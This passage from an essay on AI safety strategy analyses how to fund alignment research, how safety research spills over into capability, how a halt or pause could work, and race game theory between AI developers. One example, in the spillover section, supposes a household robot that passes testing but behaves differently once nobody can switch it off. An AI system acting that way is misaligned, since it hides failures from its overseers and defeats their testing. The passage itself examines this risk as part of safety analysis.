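Other things being equal, additional research is more likely to succeed on long shots that few people have tried. Suppose two unsolved problems might each need up to 100,000 researcher-years, with every order of magnitude equally likely at the outset. One has received 1,000 researcher-years and the other 100. Another 100 would have about a 10 percent chance of solving the neglected problem, but only about a 2 percent chance of solving the other.

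In the model, after 1,000 researcher-years without success, the next doubling of research has a 15 percent chance of succeeding, twice the chance at the start, because failure has narrowed the range of possible difficulties. The chance doubles only if the problem is sure to have a solution within the range. If there is a 70 percent chance that it doesn't, a doubling has a 2.3 percent chance of success at the start and a 2.7 percent chance after 1,000 researcher-years without success.

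Cotton-Barratt notes that the model also works badly when part of the task is predictable. If a solution is certain to need 1,000 researcher-years of routine testing, the problem can't be solved before that testing is done. In another article, Cotton-Barratt extends the argument about diminishing returns from single problems to whole research fields.

### More researchers or more time

Extra researchers help only with work they can divide among themselves. Suppose an approach would take one team ten years, and half of that time goes to steps that each depend on the one before. Ten times as many researchers could finish the other half in six months, but the whole approach would still take five and a half years. If superintelligence were three years away, researchers could not finish the approach in time, however many joined.

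A funder should start early on research whose steps must be done in order, and leave research that is easy to divide until more researchers are available. AI systems that do alignment research would help most with the easily divided work, though they might also shorten the individual steps of the sequential work. A pause helps both kinds of work.

A long sequence of steps is also fragile because one failure is enough to stop it, whereas a set of twenty alternative projects fails only if all of them do. If an approach has ten necessary steps, each with an 80 percent chance of success, all ten succeed only 11 percent of the time.

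### Who should give up computing power

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan asks where an AI company should get more computing power for safety research. In his main case, the company devotes 50 percent of its computing power to capability research, 5 percent to safety and 45 percent to customers. Doubling the safety share speeds up learning by only about a fifth, so it matters whether the extra power comes from capability research or from customers.

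Stronger models arrive on the same dates as before if the company takes the computing power from customers, but later if it takes it from capability research. The delay leaves more time to learn about safety before each advance. It also makes customers wait longer for better models and for the computing power that the company can transfer to them once capability research is finished.

Gan first supposes that customers may lose up to 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would have received during the eighteen-month climb. If customers give up a constant share of computing power, the share used for safety research can rise to 14.8 percent, which lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 58 percent. Concentrating the extra safety research near the beginning lowers it to 51 percent. If the initial risk is 25 percent, the same approach lowers it to 14 percent.

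Early safety research protects more of the later models, and it takes less away from customers because computing power is less useful to them before the models improve. The best schedule that Gan found begins with more than a third of the company's computing power in safety research and returns to 5 percent halfway through the rise in capability. In his model, shifting computing power from early to late safety research could make sense only if that research became more than about three times as productive during the rise.

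To decide where safety's share should come from, Gan compares how much taking from each source lowers the hazard with how much customers lose. Once safety has 14.8 percent, taking a little more from capability research lowers the hazard 25 percent more than taking the same amount from customers.

| After capability research ends | Hazard removed per unit of lost service, if customers pay | Hazard removed per unit of lost service, if capability research pays |
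|---|---|---|
| Customers can use all the freed computing power | 0.084 | 0.062 |
| Customers can use none of it | 0.084 | 0.111 |

The computing power should therefore come from customers if they will be able to use what is freed later, since a delay would hurt them a great deal. If they won't, capability research should give some up too. The answer changes once customers can use 63.5 percent of the company's total computing power after the climb.

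The result also changes if capability research starts with more than about 64 percent of the company's computing power, because taking one point from such a large share causes less delay. Anthropic's accounts show that at least 73 percent of its spending on computing power in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. Gan concludes from those figures that the point should come from capability research. But the 73 percent includes free users and internal uses, so research's share could be below 64 percent.

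These results depend on safety research being productive. If it is less than about 16 percent as productive as Gan inferred, moving computing power to it from capability research reduces danger less than moving computing power from customers, because slower capability progress adds state risk.

The model also has no long shots, because safety knowledge grows steadily as the company spends more. Suppose instead that there is a 70 percent chance that no research will help, and that the full-speed risk is 75 percent whether or not research can help. The early schedule would then lower the overall probability of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 68 percent, instead of to 51 percent. Gan tests his spending rules against several kinds of uncertainty and finds that it would be most useful to know whether safety research also advances capability.

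### Paying for the ability to halt

A portfolio can include work that makes a halt possible. This work is most useful if every alignment approach fails, so it is a kind of insurance against correlated failure.

Suppose nobody can halt the program today, and it ends in disaster unless an alignment project works. A funder who already supports twenty alignment projects can add either another or a project with a 2 percent chance of making a halt possible. The halt would be worth 40 if people used it after every alignment project had failed.

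| How the first twenty projects fail | Value added by another alignment project | Value added by work on halting |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| All together in 70% of cases | 0.5 | 0.6 |

If failures are independent, the alignment project is clearly better, because success is worth more than halting. If failures are correlated, the work on halting is slightly better, assuming people would notice the failure in time. If they noticed only half the time, the work on halting would add 0.3, and the alignment project would again be better.

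Some of this work is technical. Gan cites research suggesting that monitoring chips could verify limits on large training runs, and that cloud companies can tell whether a customer is training a model or using one. It is harder to tell safety research from capability research.

Other work concerns institutions. Amodei thinks embedded evaluators are the key to verifying promises about the pace of development, and compares them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Lifland wants an early pause partly to show China that the United States is serious about negotiating. Such inspection methods and agreements could also support a temporary pause, so they may be useful even if alignment is solvable and researchers only need more time.

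## When safety research speeds up the dangerous work

The funding test assumes that safety research changes only the odds of success, but the research can also speed up AI development. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product, and a tool that reveals what happens inside a model can help engineers build a stronger one. The most dangerous models may then arrive sooner, leaving everyone less time to prepare for them.

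### The spillover test

Let *g* be the gain a project would bring if every stronger model still arrived on its old date. Let *k* be the number of months by which the project brings the dangerous stage forward, and *v* the probability of success that one month's delay would add. If the program continues, the project changes the probability of success by *g* − *kv*, so it helps only if

*g* > *kv*.

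If the project also costs *c*, it is worth funding if (*g* − *kv*)(*S* − *D*) > *c*.

Gan's scenario for valuing a month's pause gives a figure for *v*, though his formula leaves out spillover from safety research to capability and he doesn't apply it to spillover himself. At the start of the eighteen-month climb, a month's delay removes 0.117 of cumulative hazard. The chance of success at full speed is 25 percent, and a small cut in cumulative hazard raises that chance by 0.25 times the cut. The month is therefore worth 0.25 × 0.117, or about 2.9 percentage points. A project that adds one point to the chance of success is justified only if it brings the climb forward by at most 1/2.9 of a month, or about ten days.

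| When the project saves time | Value of a month's delay | Most time a one-point gain may cost |
|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | 2.9 points | 10 days |
| Month 12 | 2.2 points | 14 days |
| Month 16 | −0.2 points | no limit |
| Month 17 | −3.1 points | no limit |

After month 15.9, a month's delay adds more danger than it removes, so spillover becomes a benefit. This depends on Gan's assumption that the danger ends when AI reaches the top of the climb. If the final model stayed dangerous, knowledge gained late would keep protecting people, and a late delay would be worth more.

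The value of a month's delay also depends on the starting risk. Someone who puts the risk at 10 percent instead of 75 should value a month at only about 0.8 percentage points. But a given project would also gain fewer points by that person's estimate, so the starting risk hardly affects whether the project is worthwhile. At either starting risk, a month's delay at the beginning removes about 8.4 percent of the hazard ahead, and a project is worthwhile if it removes more than that for each month it brings the dangerous work forward. To do so, it must add more safety knowledge than the whole field would ordinarily have gained in the lost time.

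An earlier arrival also lets more people live to see the benefits, but this matters little here. For someone with 40 years left, arriving a month earlier is worth about as much as a 0.05 percentage point increase in the chance of success, when that chance is 25 percent.

Spillover can also change the decision to halt. Suppose a program has a 38 percent chance of success, research would add three points, and halting is worth 40. Ignoring spillover, continuing is worth 41, slightly more than halting. But if the research also brings the dangerous stage forward by three weeks, and each month lost lowers the chance of success by three points, the program loses about two points. Continuing is then worth about 39, and the program should halt.

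### How many months a project really costs

Only the extra time lost because of the safety research counts toward *k*. Suppose a safety team finds a method that makes capability research 10 percent faster, and other researchers would have found it six months later. The team brings progress forward by 10 percent of six months, or about 18 days, a loss of about 1.8 points at the start of Gan's scenario. If nobody else would have found the method and the climb is 30 months away, the climb begins 2.7 months early, and the loss is between seven and eight points.

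The same correction applies to the gain. If others would soon have found the method, its safety benefits would soon have come anyway, and the team deserves credit only for bringing them about some months earlier.

A one-time advance brings later progress forward by a fixed amount of time without raising the rate of growth. Suppose some measure of capability doubles every six months, and a discovery adds 10 percent to it at once. Every later level then arrives about 25 days sooner. The difference in capability keeps growing, but the time saved stays the same, so compounding is no reason to count the discovery as more than 25 days. A discovery that permanently attracts more money or talent does raise the rate of growth, so each later level arrives earlier by a wider margin.

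### How safety work reaches capability

Safety research speeds up the dangerous work most directly when it improves the product. Customers can use more of a model's ability when it does what they ask, so they will pay more for it. Shared tools, such as software that runs thousands of tests or a method for finding where a model stores a skill, also help anyone who wants a stronger model.

Safety research can speed up the dangerous work by attracting investment. If the research removes failures that embarrass a company, investors may put more money into the company, which can then buy more chips. One successful product can also persuade other companies to enter the field. Investment works more slowly than the other routes but may matter more, because it is the most likely to turn a short advance into a lasting increase in speed.

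Safer systems also get more use. Suppose each use of a system has a one in 100,000 chance of starting a disaster, and people use it 10,000 times. The total risk is about 9.5 percent. If research halves the risk of each use and people then use the system three times as much, the total rises to about 14 percent. Halving the risk per use raises the total if use more than doubles. With a 90 percent cut, use would have to grow more than tenfold to raise the total. The additional use also brings benefits, so a higher total risk isn't always a reason to reject the research, but those benefits have to be large if the disaster would be irreversible.

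The most important increase in use may be the initial launch. Suppose success is worth 100, disaster 0 and halting 40, so everyone together should accept a risk of disaster of at most 60 percent. Suppose also that a company will launch once the risk falls below 80 percent, because other people would bear most of the loss. If research lowers the risk from 85 to 70 percent, the company launches and the expected value falls from 40 to 30, even though the system is safer. If the research had lowered the risk to 50 percent, the launch would have been worth 50, and everyone would have gained.

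Research is most likely to backfire in this way when it removes visible failures but leaves hidden ones. For example, a household robot that sometimes injures children will not sell. If research eliminates those injuries in testing, the robot will sell very well, even if it would behave differently once nobody could switch it off.

### Evidence on the size of the spillover

The best-known dispute is over training on human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to produce the kind those people prefer. Safety researchers helped develop the method, and OpenAI used it to make ChatGPT. Critics blamed the method for the boom in AI investment that followed.

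Paul Christiano, who had worked on the method at OpenAI, defended it in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023). He thought its effect on the pace of AI was modest and that researchers needed it before they could study harder alignment problems. He also argued that leaving models less useful than they could be would only have made later progress more abrupt. Under the spillover test, a method that brings dangerous AI forward by three months is worthwhile only if it also gives the field more than three ordinary months' worth of safety knowledge. To settle the dispute, the two sides would have to estimate both the acceleration and the safety knowledge gained, which is hard because nobody can observe how AI would have developed without the method.

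In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues (2024) compared dozens of models and found that scores on many safety benchmarks rise closely with general capability. This shows that stronger models score better on these tests even if nobody tries to make them safer, so some of the apparent gain from safety research would have come anyway. The finding is a better reason to lower estimates of *g* than to raise estimates of *k*, because it doesn't show that safety research speeds up AI.

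More recent work calculates the effect but still doesn't measure it directly in months. Gan tests a version of his model in which a fifth of the computing power used for safety also advances capability. At the usual shares, safety research then adds as much to capability as 1 percent of the company's computing power would, while capability research receives 50 percent. Without that contribution, the eighteen-month climb would take only about three days longer, a delay worth at most a third of a percentage point.

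In the model, safety research would progress half as fast without dedicated computing power, raising the risk of catastrophe at full speed from 75 percent to 93.5 percent. Even if computing power used for safety advanced capability as effectively as capability research does, it would shorten the climb in capability by only about half a month and add less than two percentage points to the risk. On these assumptions, the benefit of ordinary safety research far exceeds the harm from spillover. But the model makes spillover proportional to computing power, so it can't represent a single discovery that changes what investors think AI is worth.

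Spillover has a less reassuring effect on rules for slowing AI. Gan sets each rule below to delay AI by up to a year, except the one that takes computing power only from customers, which causes no delay.

| Rule | Fall in risk without spillover | Fall in risk with spillover of a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares for customers and safety research | 58.6 points | 58.6 points |
| Year's pause with extra safety research | 54.8 points | 48.7 points |
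| More safety research at customers' expense | 29.1 points | 27.7 points |
| Ceiling on monthly risk | 10.5 points | −23.9 points |

Minimum shares work as well as before because the regulator can offset the spillover by cutting capability research from 7.7 to about 3 percent of computing power. The ceiling, however, becomes harmful. In Gan's design, a company that nears the ceiling moves computing power from capability research to safety research. With spillover, capability would still advance at about 46 percent of its full pace even if the company moved all of that computing power. If that is too fast, the company has to cut safety research as well, so it learns more slowly while it stays near the ceiling.

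A regulator would therefore like to know how large the spillover is before writing the rules. Gan calculates that a regulator who had to fix the shares in advance could end up with a risk 5.9 points higher than an informed regulator would choose. Learning whether spillover exists would remove that error, while learning whether safety research is weak would not reduce it at all. In this calculation, spillover is a reason to do more safety research, because the research then delays better models less than expected and customers lose less.

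Companies don't yet keep the records needed to settle the matter. Anthropic's 6 percent estimate for safety, for example, relied on best-effort labels. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies agreed in a White House accord to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, but the accord doesn't set an amount of computing power for safety. Auditors would have to check how much each company devotes to safety and whether the same work makes its models more capable.

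### AI systems that do alignment research

AI systems could produce much more alignment research, which is why Carlsmith puts so much hope in them. But a system that can design experiments on deception can probably also design experiments on making models more capable. Suppose the dangerous stage is 24 months away, and AI makes capability research 50 percent faster. The stage then arrives in 16 months, and safety research must also become at least 50 percent faster for people to know as much about safety by then as they would have known after 24 months.

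Safety research could easily fall behind. In Gan's scenario, capability research becomes 28 times as fast as capability rises, partly because computing power grows and partly because stronger models do better research. Safety knowledge grows at a constant monthly rate, so the last small advance in capability leaves only one twenty-eighth as much time for safety research as an equal advance at the beginning. Even if safety research became three times as productive by the end, the last advance would bring only about a ninth as much new safety knowledge as the first.

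Progress in capability is also easier to check. A developer can see within days whether a new training method raises a model's scores, but may not know for years whether an alignment method works on stronger models. AI systems will probably be more useful at first for research with quick and reliable tests, so they would speed up capability research more than alignment research.

Developers have some control over whether their AI systems speed up safety research more than capability research. They can assign their best systems to alignment first, or give them more computing power for safety experiments than for training stronger models. A company that promises to automate alignment research but lets the same systems work freely on capability has given no reason to expect safety research to advance faster.

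### When speed lowers the total risk

If the world is already dangerous, moving through the danger quickly may be safer than moving through it slowly. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, give the most careful version of this argument. In their simplest model, the hazard depends only on the level of technology. The cumulative hazard is then the hazard at each level multiplied by the time spent there, summed over all levels. Faster progress shortens the time spent at every level without changing the hazards, so the cumulative hazard falls.

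In this model, if the hazard never falls toward zero, a catastrophe is eventually certain, and speed can't make it more likely. If the hazard does eventually fall toward zero, speed brings safety sooner. Stopping forever is the worst policy because it keeps the hazard constant, and any constant hazard eventually causes a catastrophe.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also explain why the hazard might fall. As people become richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose, so they are willing to give up more for safety. The hazard may then rise at first and fall later. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this pattern an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after economists' similar curve for pollution. In their main model, this gives humanity a chance of lasting survival only if γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, is above 1.

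In their illustration, the hazard today is about 0.1 percent a year, and humanity has about a 65 percent chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe caused by its own technology. Jumping ten years ahead would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. That is small compared with Gan's scenario, where a one-month delay at the start is worth 2.9 points, or 0.8 if the starting risk is only 10 percent. Someone could accept both models and conclude that technology in general should move faster and AI more slowly.

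The argument for speed also applies only if everything that affects the risk speeds up equally. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which technology raises the hazard while protective policies and tools improve on a schedule that doesn't depend on technology. Suppose the hazard is *A*/(1 + *t*)², where *A* is the level of technology and *t* is time. If *A* equals the square root of 1 + *t*, the cumulative hazard is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14 percent. If *A* grows in proportion to 1 + *t* or faster, the cumulative hazard grows without limit and a catastrophe is certain.

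Spillover from safety research could speed up the dangerous work. Research that makes stronger AI arrive sooner doesn't also speed up the laws, inspection methods and international agreements that might control it.

Step risk, the risk that comes with each experiment, weakens the argument further because speed doesn't reduce it. If that risk rises when many experiments happen at once, speed increases the total. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that a good safety policy can make speed helpful even then, because one precaution may protect against several dangers, as monitoring wastewater for new diseases protects against every laboratory. They warn that this advantage is smaller in reality than in their model, since many precautions, such as safety equipment, have to be repeated in each laboratory.

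The newer version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025) concludes that the rate of technological growth with the lowest risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". But it also says that faster growth increases transition risk if the hazard rises more than in proportion to the rate of experiments. And a positive long-run growth rate is compatible with a year's pause in one technology. The business newsletter 2PM therefore goes too far in *Strategy* (2026) when it takes the paper as proof that pausing only increases danger, despite quoting the passage on transition risk.

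A commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth* objects that stagnation might be better if the risk is low today and about to become very high. We can test this with the illustration that assumes a 65 percent chance of survival. Standing still for a century at a hazard of 0.1 percent a year would carry a risk of about 9.5 percent, so the wait would be worthwhile if it lowered the later risk from 35 percent to below about 28 percent. Stagnation would only add danger if people learned nothing during that century, but even moderate progress on safety would lower the overall risk.

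The commenter also mentions spending more on safety while growth stays the same. This is close to *differential technological development*, the policy of speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones so that the protection arrives first. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may reduce risk more than changing the speed of all research. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* recommends the policy to reduce total risk from all sources. The spillover test checks whether a particular project serves this policy, since a project that brings forward both protection and danger may still leave the protection further behind.

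### Compute overhang

A related argument for speed is that slowing down now may only make later progress faster. A *compute overhang* is a stock of computing power that developers have but aren't yet using to advance AI. If chips pile up during a pause, developers can train much larger models as soon as it ends. Ideas can also build up an overhang, when existing models could do much more with untried methods. On this view, research that makes today's models more capable uses up the easy improvements while models are still fairly weak, and leaves fewer for a sudden rush later.

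The argument reduces *k* only if developers are almost certain to use up the overhang before the dangerous stage anyway, and if using it up sooner doesn't attract new investment or lead to further discoveries. If an unused method is the only thing developers still need to build dangerous AI, finding it early brings the danger forward. The boom that followed ChatGPT is a reason to doubt the second condition.

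A sudden rush isn't necessarily more dangerous, either. Gan considers a year's pause at the start of the climb, during which computing power keeps growing but safety research makes no progress. The company then resumes at up to twice its former pace and finishes only about five months late. Waiting adds 0.028 of cumulative hazard, but moving faster through the later, more dangerous levels avoids 0.201, so the risk of catastrophe falls by 4.7 percentage points. The same pause raises the risk if it begins after month 12.8.

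That result assumes that each advance carries the same step risk however fast it happens. If doubling the speed instead doubled the step risk of each advance, the faster climb after the pause would add about 0.29 of step risk, more than the 0.17 that the pause removes overall, and the probability of catastrophe would rise by nearly three percentage points. This is a serious possibility, because developers who rush may skip tests or miss warnings. The overhang is a reason to control how fast development resumes after a pause, for example by limiting the computing power companies may use at first.

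### Choosing topics, withholding results and waiting

The simplest remedy is to choose research with little spillover. Work on detecting deception or containing a dangerous model seems less likely to improve products than work on making models more helpful. But ruling out every project with some spillover would sometimes mean rejecting the better one. At the start of Gan's scenario, a method that gains three points but loses two weeks is worth about 1.7 points, more than a method that gains one point and loses no time.

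Researchers can also keep their results private. In 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most of its research internal unless it decided publishing a result would help safety. Soares has said he supports interpretability research but that some of it should stay private if it could greatly advance AI. Justin Shovelain and Elliot Mckernon of Convergence Analysis suggested sharing such work only with selected people.

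A private result protects fewer systems. Suppose a method would add one point if every company used it, but only 0.3 points if its inventor used it alone. Publishing it adds 0.7 points, so at the start of Gan's scenario, publishing is worthwhile if it brings the climb forward by less than about a week. Publishing the safety findings without the details that would help train stronger models may preserve most of the benefit while bringing the climb forward much less.

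*I Would Have Solved Alignment* argues that fear of speeding up AI has become more harmful than the speed itself. The essay criticizes people who refuse to work at AI companies, avoid promising research or keep results secret. It accepts that some ways of slowing AI may be worthwhile, such as government rules, which would also bind people who don't share these worries. When only worried people withdraw, the companies lose the staff most likely to insist on caution, and alignment researchers lose access to the best models. Governments may also stop taking the danger seriously if few leading AI researchers believe in it. The essay quotes a participant in MIRI's secrecy policy who later thought it had been too cautious about sharing.

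A rough calculation supports part of this objection. Suppose 5,000 equally productive people work on capability and 500 on safety, and each field's progress is proportional to its staff. A capability researcher who quits slows AI by one part in 5,000. If they then move to safety, they also speed up that field by one part in 500. Since a month of delay is worth about as much as a month of learning by the whole safety field, joining safety does about ten times as much good as leaving capability. A typical safety researcher would do more harm than good only if their work advanced capability as much as ten capability researchers did. Most safety work surely has a much smaller effect on capability, though an exceptional discovery might not.

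The calculation is a much weaker argument for staying in capability research to influence a company. A researcher's influence would have to be worth more than the progress they contribute, and the essay doesn't estimate that influence. It also leaves readers to judge how much all these withdrawals slow AI down.

A reply to the essay argues for deciding case by case whether to publish. Its author sometimes thinks of an idea that anyone building advanced AI would eventually need. Someone else will publish it sooner or later, so the author keeps it private until then and meanwhile thinks about what it means for safety. This makes sense for an idea that mainly helps capability. But if other safety researchers could build on the idea, keeping it private delays their work too, and the author has to weigh that delay against the time gained. The author admits to never knowing whether these decisions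 are right, but still prefers them to a blanket rule.

Pausing the training of stronger models while research continues would remove much of the dilemma. Researchers could study promising but risky topics without immediately bringing stronger models closer, and could share results more freely with one another. The protection would be incomplete if companies saved up improvements and used them all when the pause ended, or if rivals outside the pause used them at once.

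The pause would also have to limit what models can do, however a company labels its research. With Gan's spillover of a fifth, a company that stopped all capability research and moved the computing power to safety would still advance at almost half its former speed. Inspectors who checked only the labels would report that development had stopped. Inspectors would therefore need to test the models regularly during the pause and have the authority to stop safety projects that were making the models much more capable.

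## When others continue after one developer halts

A government or group of governments might be able to halt the whole program, but a company can halt only its own work. Suppose a developer does 30 percent of the work on the most capable models, and rivals would take over four fifths of that work if the developer stopped. Halting would then remove only a fifth of 30 percent, or 6 percent of the program.

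The developer therefore has to compare two worlds in which the program continues, and can't value its own halt at 40, the value of stopping everything. In Gan's scenario, the risk at full speed is 75 percent, so continuing at that speed is worth 25. If progress is proportional to the amount of work, removing 6 percent of the work makes the eighteen-month climb about five weeks longer. By Gan's formulas, this adds about two percentage points to the chance of success, so the halt is worth about 27 if nothing else changes.

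A developer that halts may also stop its safety research. Five weeks of delay are worth about as much as 4 percent of what the whole field learns about safety during the climb. If the halt reduces the field's learning by more than that, it raises the risk. A halt that reduced the learning by 10 percent would have a value of about 22, which is lower than the value of continuing. The developer could avoid this loss by keeping its safety team, provided it could still pay the team and give it models worth studying.

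Halting also reduces the developer's influence over laws and its rivals' standards, but it might persuade others to stop. If a halt lost 10 percent of the safety learning but had a 15 percent chance of leading everyone else to halt, its expected benefits and harms would be equal. So only if a developer thinks its example would have little effect can it consistently want the whole program to stop and refuse to stop alone.

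### "Someone else will build it"

In a passage that Lawfare quotes, Anthropic calls its decision to build a technology it considers dangerous "a calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming regardless, the company reasons, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier. The argument needs several things to be true:

- Rivals would do most of the developer's work, nearly as soon.
- The developer's presence makes the outcome better. Replacement by rivals shows only that its presence does little harm.
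- Its decision has little effect on what rivals decide.

A leader that halts also slows its rivals, because they learn from it. In the calibration of *Agreements Have a Clock*, the follower gets 81 percent of its initial progress from ideas that spread from the leader. A leader is therefore harder for rivals to replace than a follower is.

Every developer can make this argument at the same time. Suppose five developers each do 20 percent of the work, and rivals would replace four fifths of any one developer's share. Each can truthfully say that halting alone would remove only 4 percent of the program. Those figures add up to 20 percent, yet the whole program would stop if all five halted. Most of the work continues only because each developer expects the others to continue. The developers also can't all be the most careful. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, complains that each American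 company claims to be the only one that would deploy the technology morally.

The argument is weaker for a country than for a company, and weaker still for a coalition. These shares are illustrative:

| Who halts | Share of frontier work | Part that others replace | Part of the program removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company | 30% | 80% | 6% |
| One country | 80% | 25% | 60% |
| A coalition of countries | 95% | 10% | 86% |

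If one company halts, a competitor can hire its staff and win its customers within months. A country can stop all its companies together, so only foreign developers can replace them. A coalition of countries mainly faces risks from outsiders and from members who cheat. Companies could also form a coalition. In a letter, the New York State Assembly (2026) asked all the frontier companies to negotiate a joint framework for pacing, with outside verification. Amodei warns that some forms of coordination between companies raise legal problems and would need government support.

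### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* disputes this description and lets readers enter their own estimates of the danger.

An example shows how much depends on those estimates. Suppose two countries each value their own success at 100, the other's success at 30, a joint halt at 40 and disaster at 0. A country racing alone has a 35 percent chance of success. If both race, they cut corners, and the chance that one of them succeeds is 25 percent, with each equally likely to win.

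| | The other halts | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | 40 | 10.5 |
| Race | 35 | 16.3 |

Each country should do whatever it expects the other to do, halt or race. This isn't a prisoner's dilemma, because neither country wants to race if the other halts. To halt, each needs confidence that the other will too.

Suppose alignment research raises the chance of success for a country racing alone from 35 to 45 percent and changes nothing else. Racing alone is now worth 45, more than the 40 from a joint halt, so each country should race whatever the other does. This makes the game a prisoner's dilemma, and the countries need enforcement to keep a joint halt that trust alone could have sustained before.

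In the original example, each country should also halt, even if the other raced, if it valued the other's success at more than about 56, because racing would add too much danger to justify the chance of winning.

### Why competitors cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Enmity, *e*, ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind losing to another team's safe AI, to 1, where it considers such a loss as bad as a disaster.

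If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each of *n* teams has a 1/*n* chance of winning. Cutting safety by a small amount *ε* raises a team's chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*. It also adds *ε* to the danger if the team would have won anyway, which costs *ε*/*n*. The gain and the cost are equal when

*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

with a maximum of 1. At that level no team can gain by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs, a situation called a Nash equilibrium.

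Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their analysis implies these probabilities of disaster:

| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
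| Two teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

The race is safer when enmity is lower and when *μ* is higher, meaning that skill counts for more than cutting corners. It is more dangerous when teams know about capabilities, because a team that knows it is weak or that a rival is close behind has a stronger reason to take risks.

In the model, one team's exit matters more when fewer teams remain. With *e* and *μ* at 1 and no information, going from five teams to four lowers the risk only from 80 to 75 percent. Going from two teams to one eliminates the risk, because the remaining team has nobody to beat. But all the teams in the model respond to competition in the same way, so we can't use it to predict what happens when the most careful team leaves.

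*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more companies, each company puts a larger share into speed, and existential risk rises. Above a critical number of companies, each races even though the expected value of reaching AGI is negative.

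Continuing a risky program can be rational for a company if its rivals would continue anyway. Suppose winning safely is worth 50 to the company, a disaster is worth −100 to it whoever causes it, and any winner has a 60 percent chance of causing one. Winning has an expected value of 0.4 × 50 − 0.6 × 100 = −40. If a rival wins instead, the company gets no prize and faces the same risk of disaster, so its expected value is −60. The company would therefore prefer to be the winner if somebody is certain to win. All the companies might still be better off if nobody raced.

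In the model, however, if one company can credibly commit to moving more slowly and safely, its competitors should slow down too (UChicago Harris, 2026). In the example of the 30 percent developer, rivals speed up to fill the gap. If they slowed down instead, the developer's restraint would reduce the total work by more than its own share. Credible commitment is difficult for companies whose promises to stop depend on what rivals do.

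The same model implies that giving companies more resources always speeds up AI, but raises the risk only when many companies compete. With few enough companies, the extra resources improve safety. A government project that put safety first could also lead private companies to be more cautious.

### When restraint can last

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose once and can't respond to one another. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can change speed at any time. Safety advances steadily, but more slowly than the firms can at top speed. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits forever. A firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's.

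For example, suppose safety advances at half of top speed. Racing raises a firm's profits at a rate of 100 percent a year, while a racing rival lowers them at 90 percent. Profits then grow by 10 percent a year if both firms race and by 5 percent if both keep pace with safety. If the hazard is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety, the model gives these results:

| Yearly hazard of getting ahead of safety | What can last |
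|---|---|
| Below 5% | Racing, but not joint restraint |
| 5% to 50% | Either racing or joint restraint |
| Above 50% | Joint restraint, but not perpetual racing |

The lower limit is the extra growth that both firms get by racing together. The upper limit is the growth that a firm gives up by slowing down while its rival races. Between these limits, both firms would do better if they both slowed down, but neither gains by slowing down if its rival never does.

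These limits are far too high for the public, because the firms count only their own lost profits. Society might want to stop at a hazard of 1 percent a year, but the firms would race. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if firms also cared about the harm to everyone else. Faster safety research would also help by leaving less to gain from racing. If safety advanced at 80 percent of top speed, the limits would fall to 2 and 20 percent.

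When restraint begins with one firm ahead, the leader waits while the follower races to catch up, and then both keep pace with safety. So a rival that speeds up just after the leader slows down may still be cooperating. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that waits and then finds that its rival won't slow down loses about 1.5 percent of its value, compared with racing from the start. If the rival does slow down, their formulas imply that the leader gains about 7 percent, so trying restraint is worthwhile if the rival has at least a one-in-six chance of joining.

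Hidden progress makes restraint harder. If a firm's latest models stay secret until it deploys them, it can race for months and build a lasting lead before its rival reacts. In the example with limits of 5 and 50 percent, suppose firms also discount future profits at 15 percent a year. Joint restraint can then last only if the delay between development and deployment is at most 2.6 months when the hazard is 6 percent, or 11.5 months when it is 10 percent. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators, such as staff from the testing organization METR, could shorten the delay by reporting on internal models.

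This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who find that information makes a race more dangerous. The results differ because Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to what they observe. A team that chooses only once is tempted to cut corners when it knows how close a rival is, but a team that can act again can retaliate if it sees a rival cheat. Publishing capability scores would therefore help to enforce an agreement between developers, but could do harm if there is none.

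People may also race for reasons these models leave out. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) used a game in which safe development moved a player forward one step and unsafe development one and a half. The game lasted nine rounds on average, and the player ahead at the end won a prize but could suffer a setback. Players who fell behind turned to unsafe development. Companies may not behave like players in a game, but the result suggests that a developer that loses its lead by pausing might be less careful when it resumes.

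### What a lead of four to eight months allows

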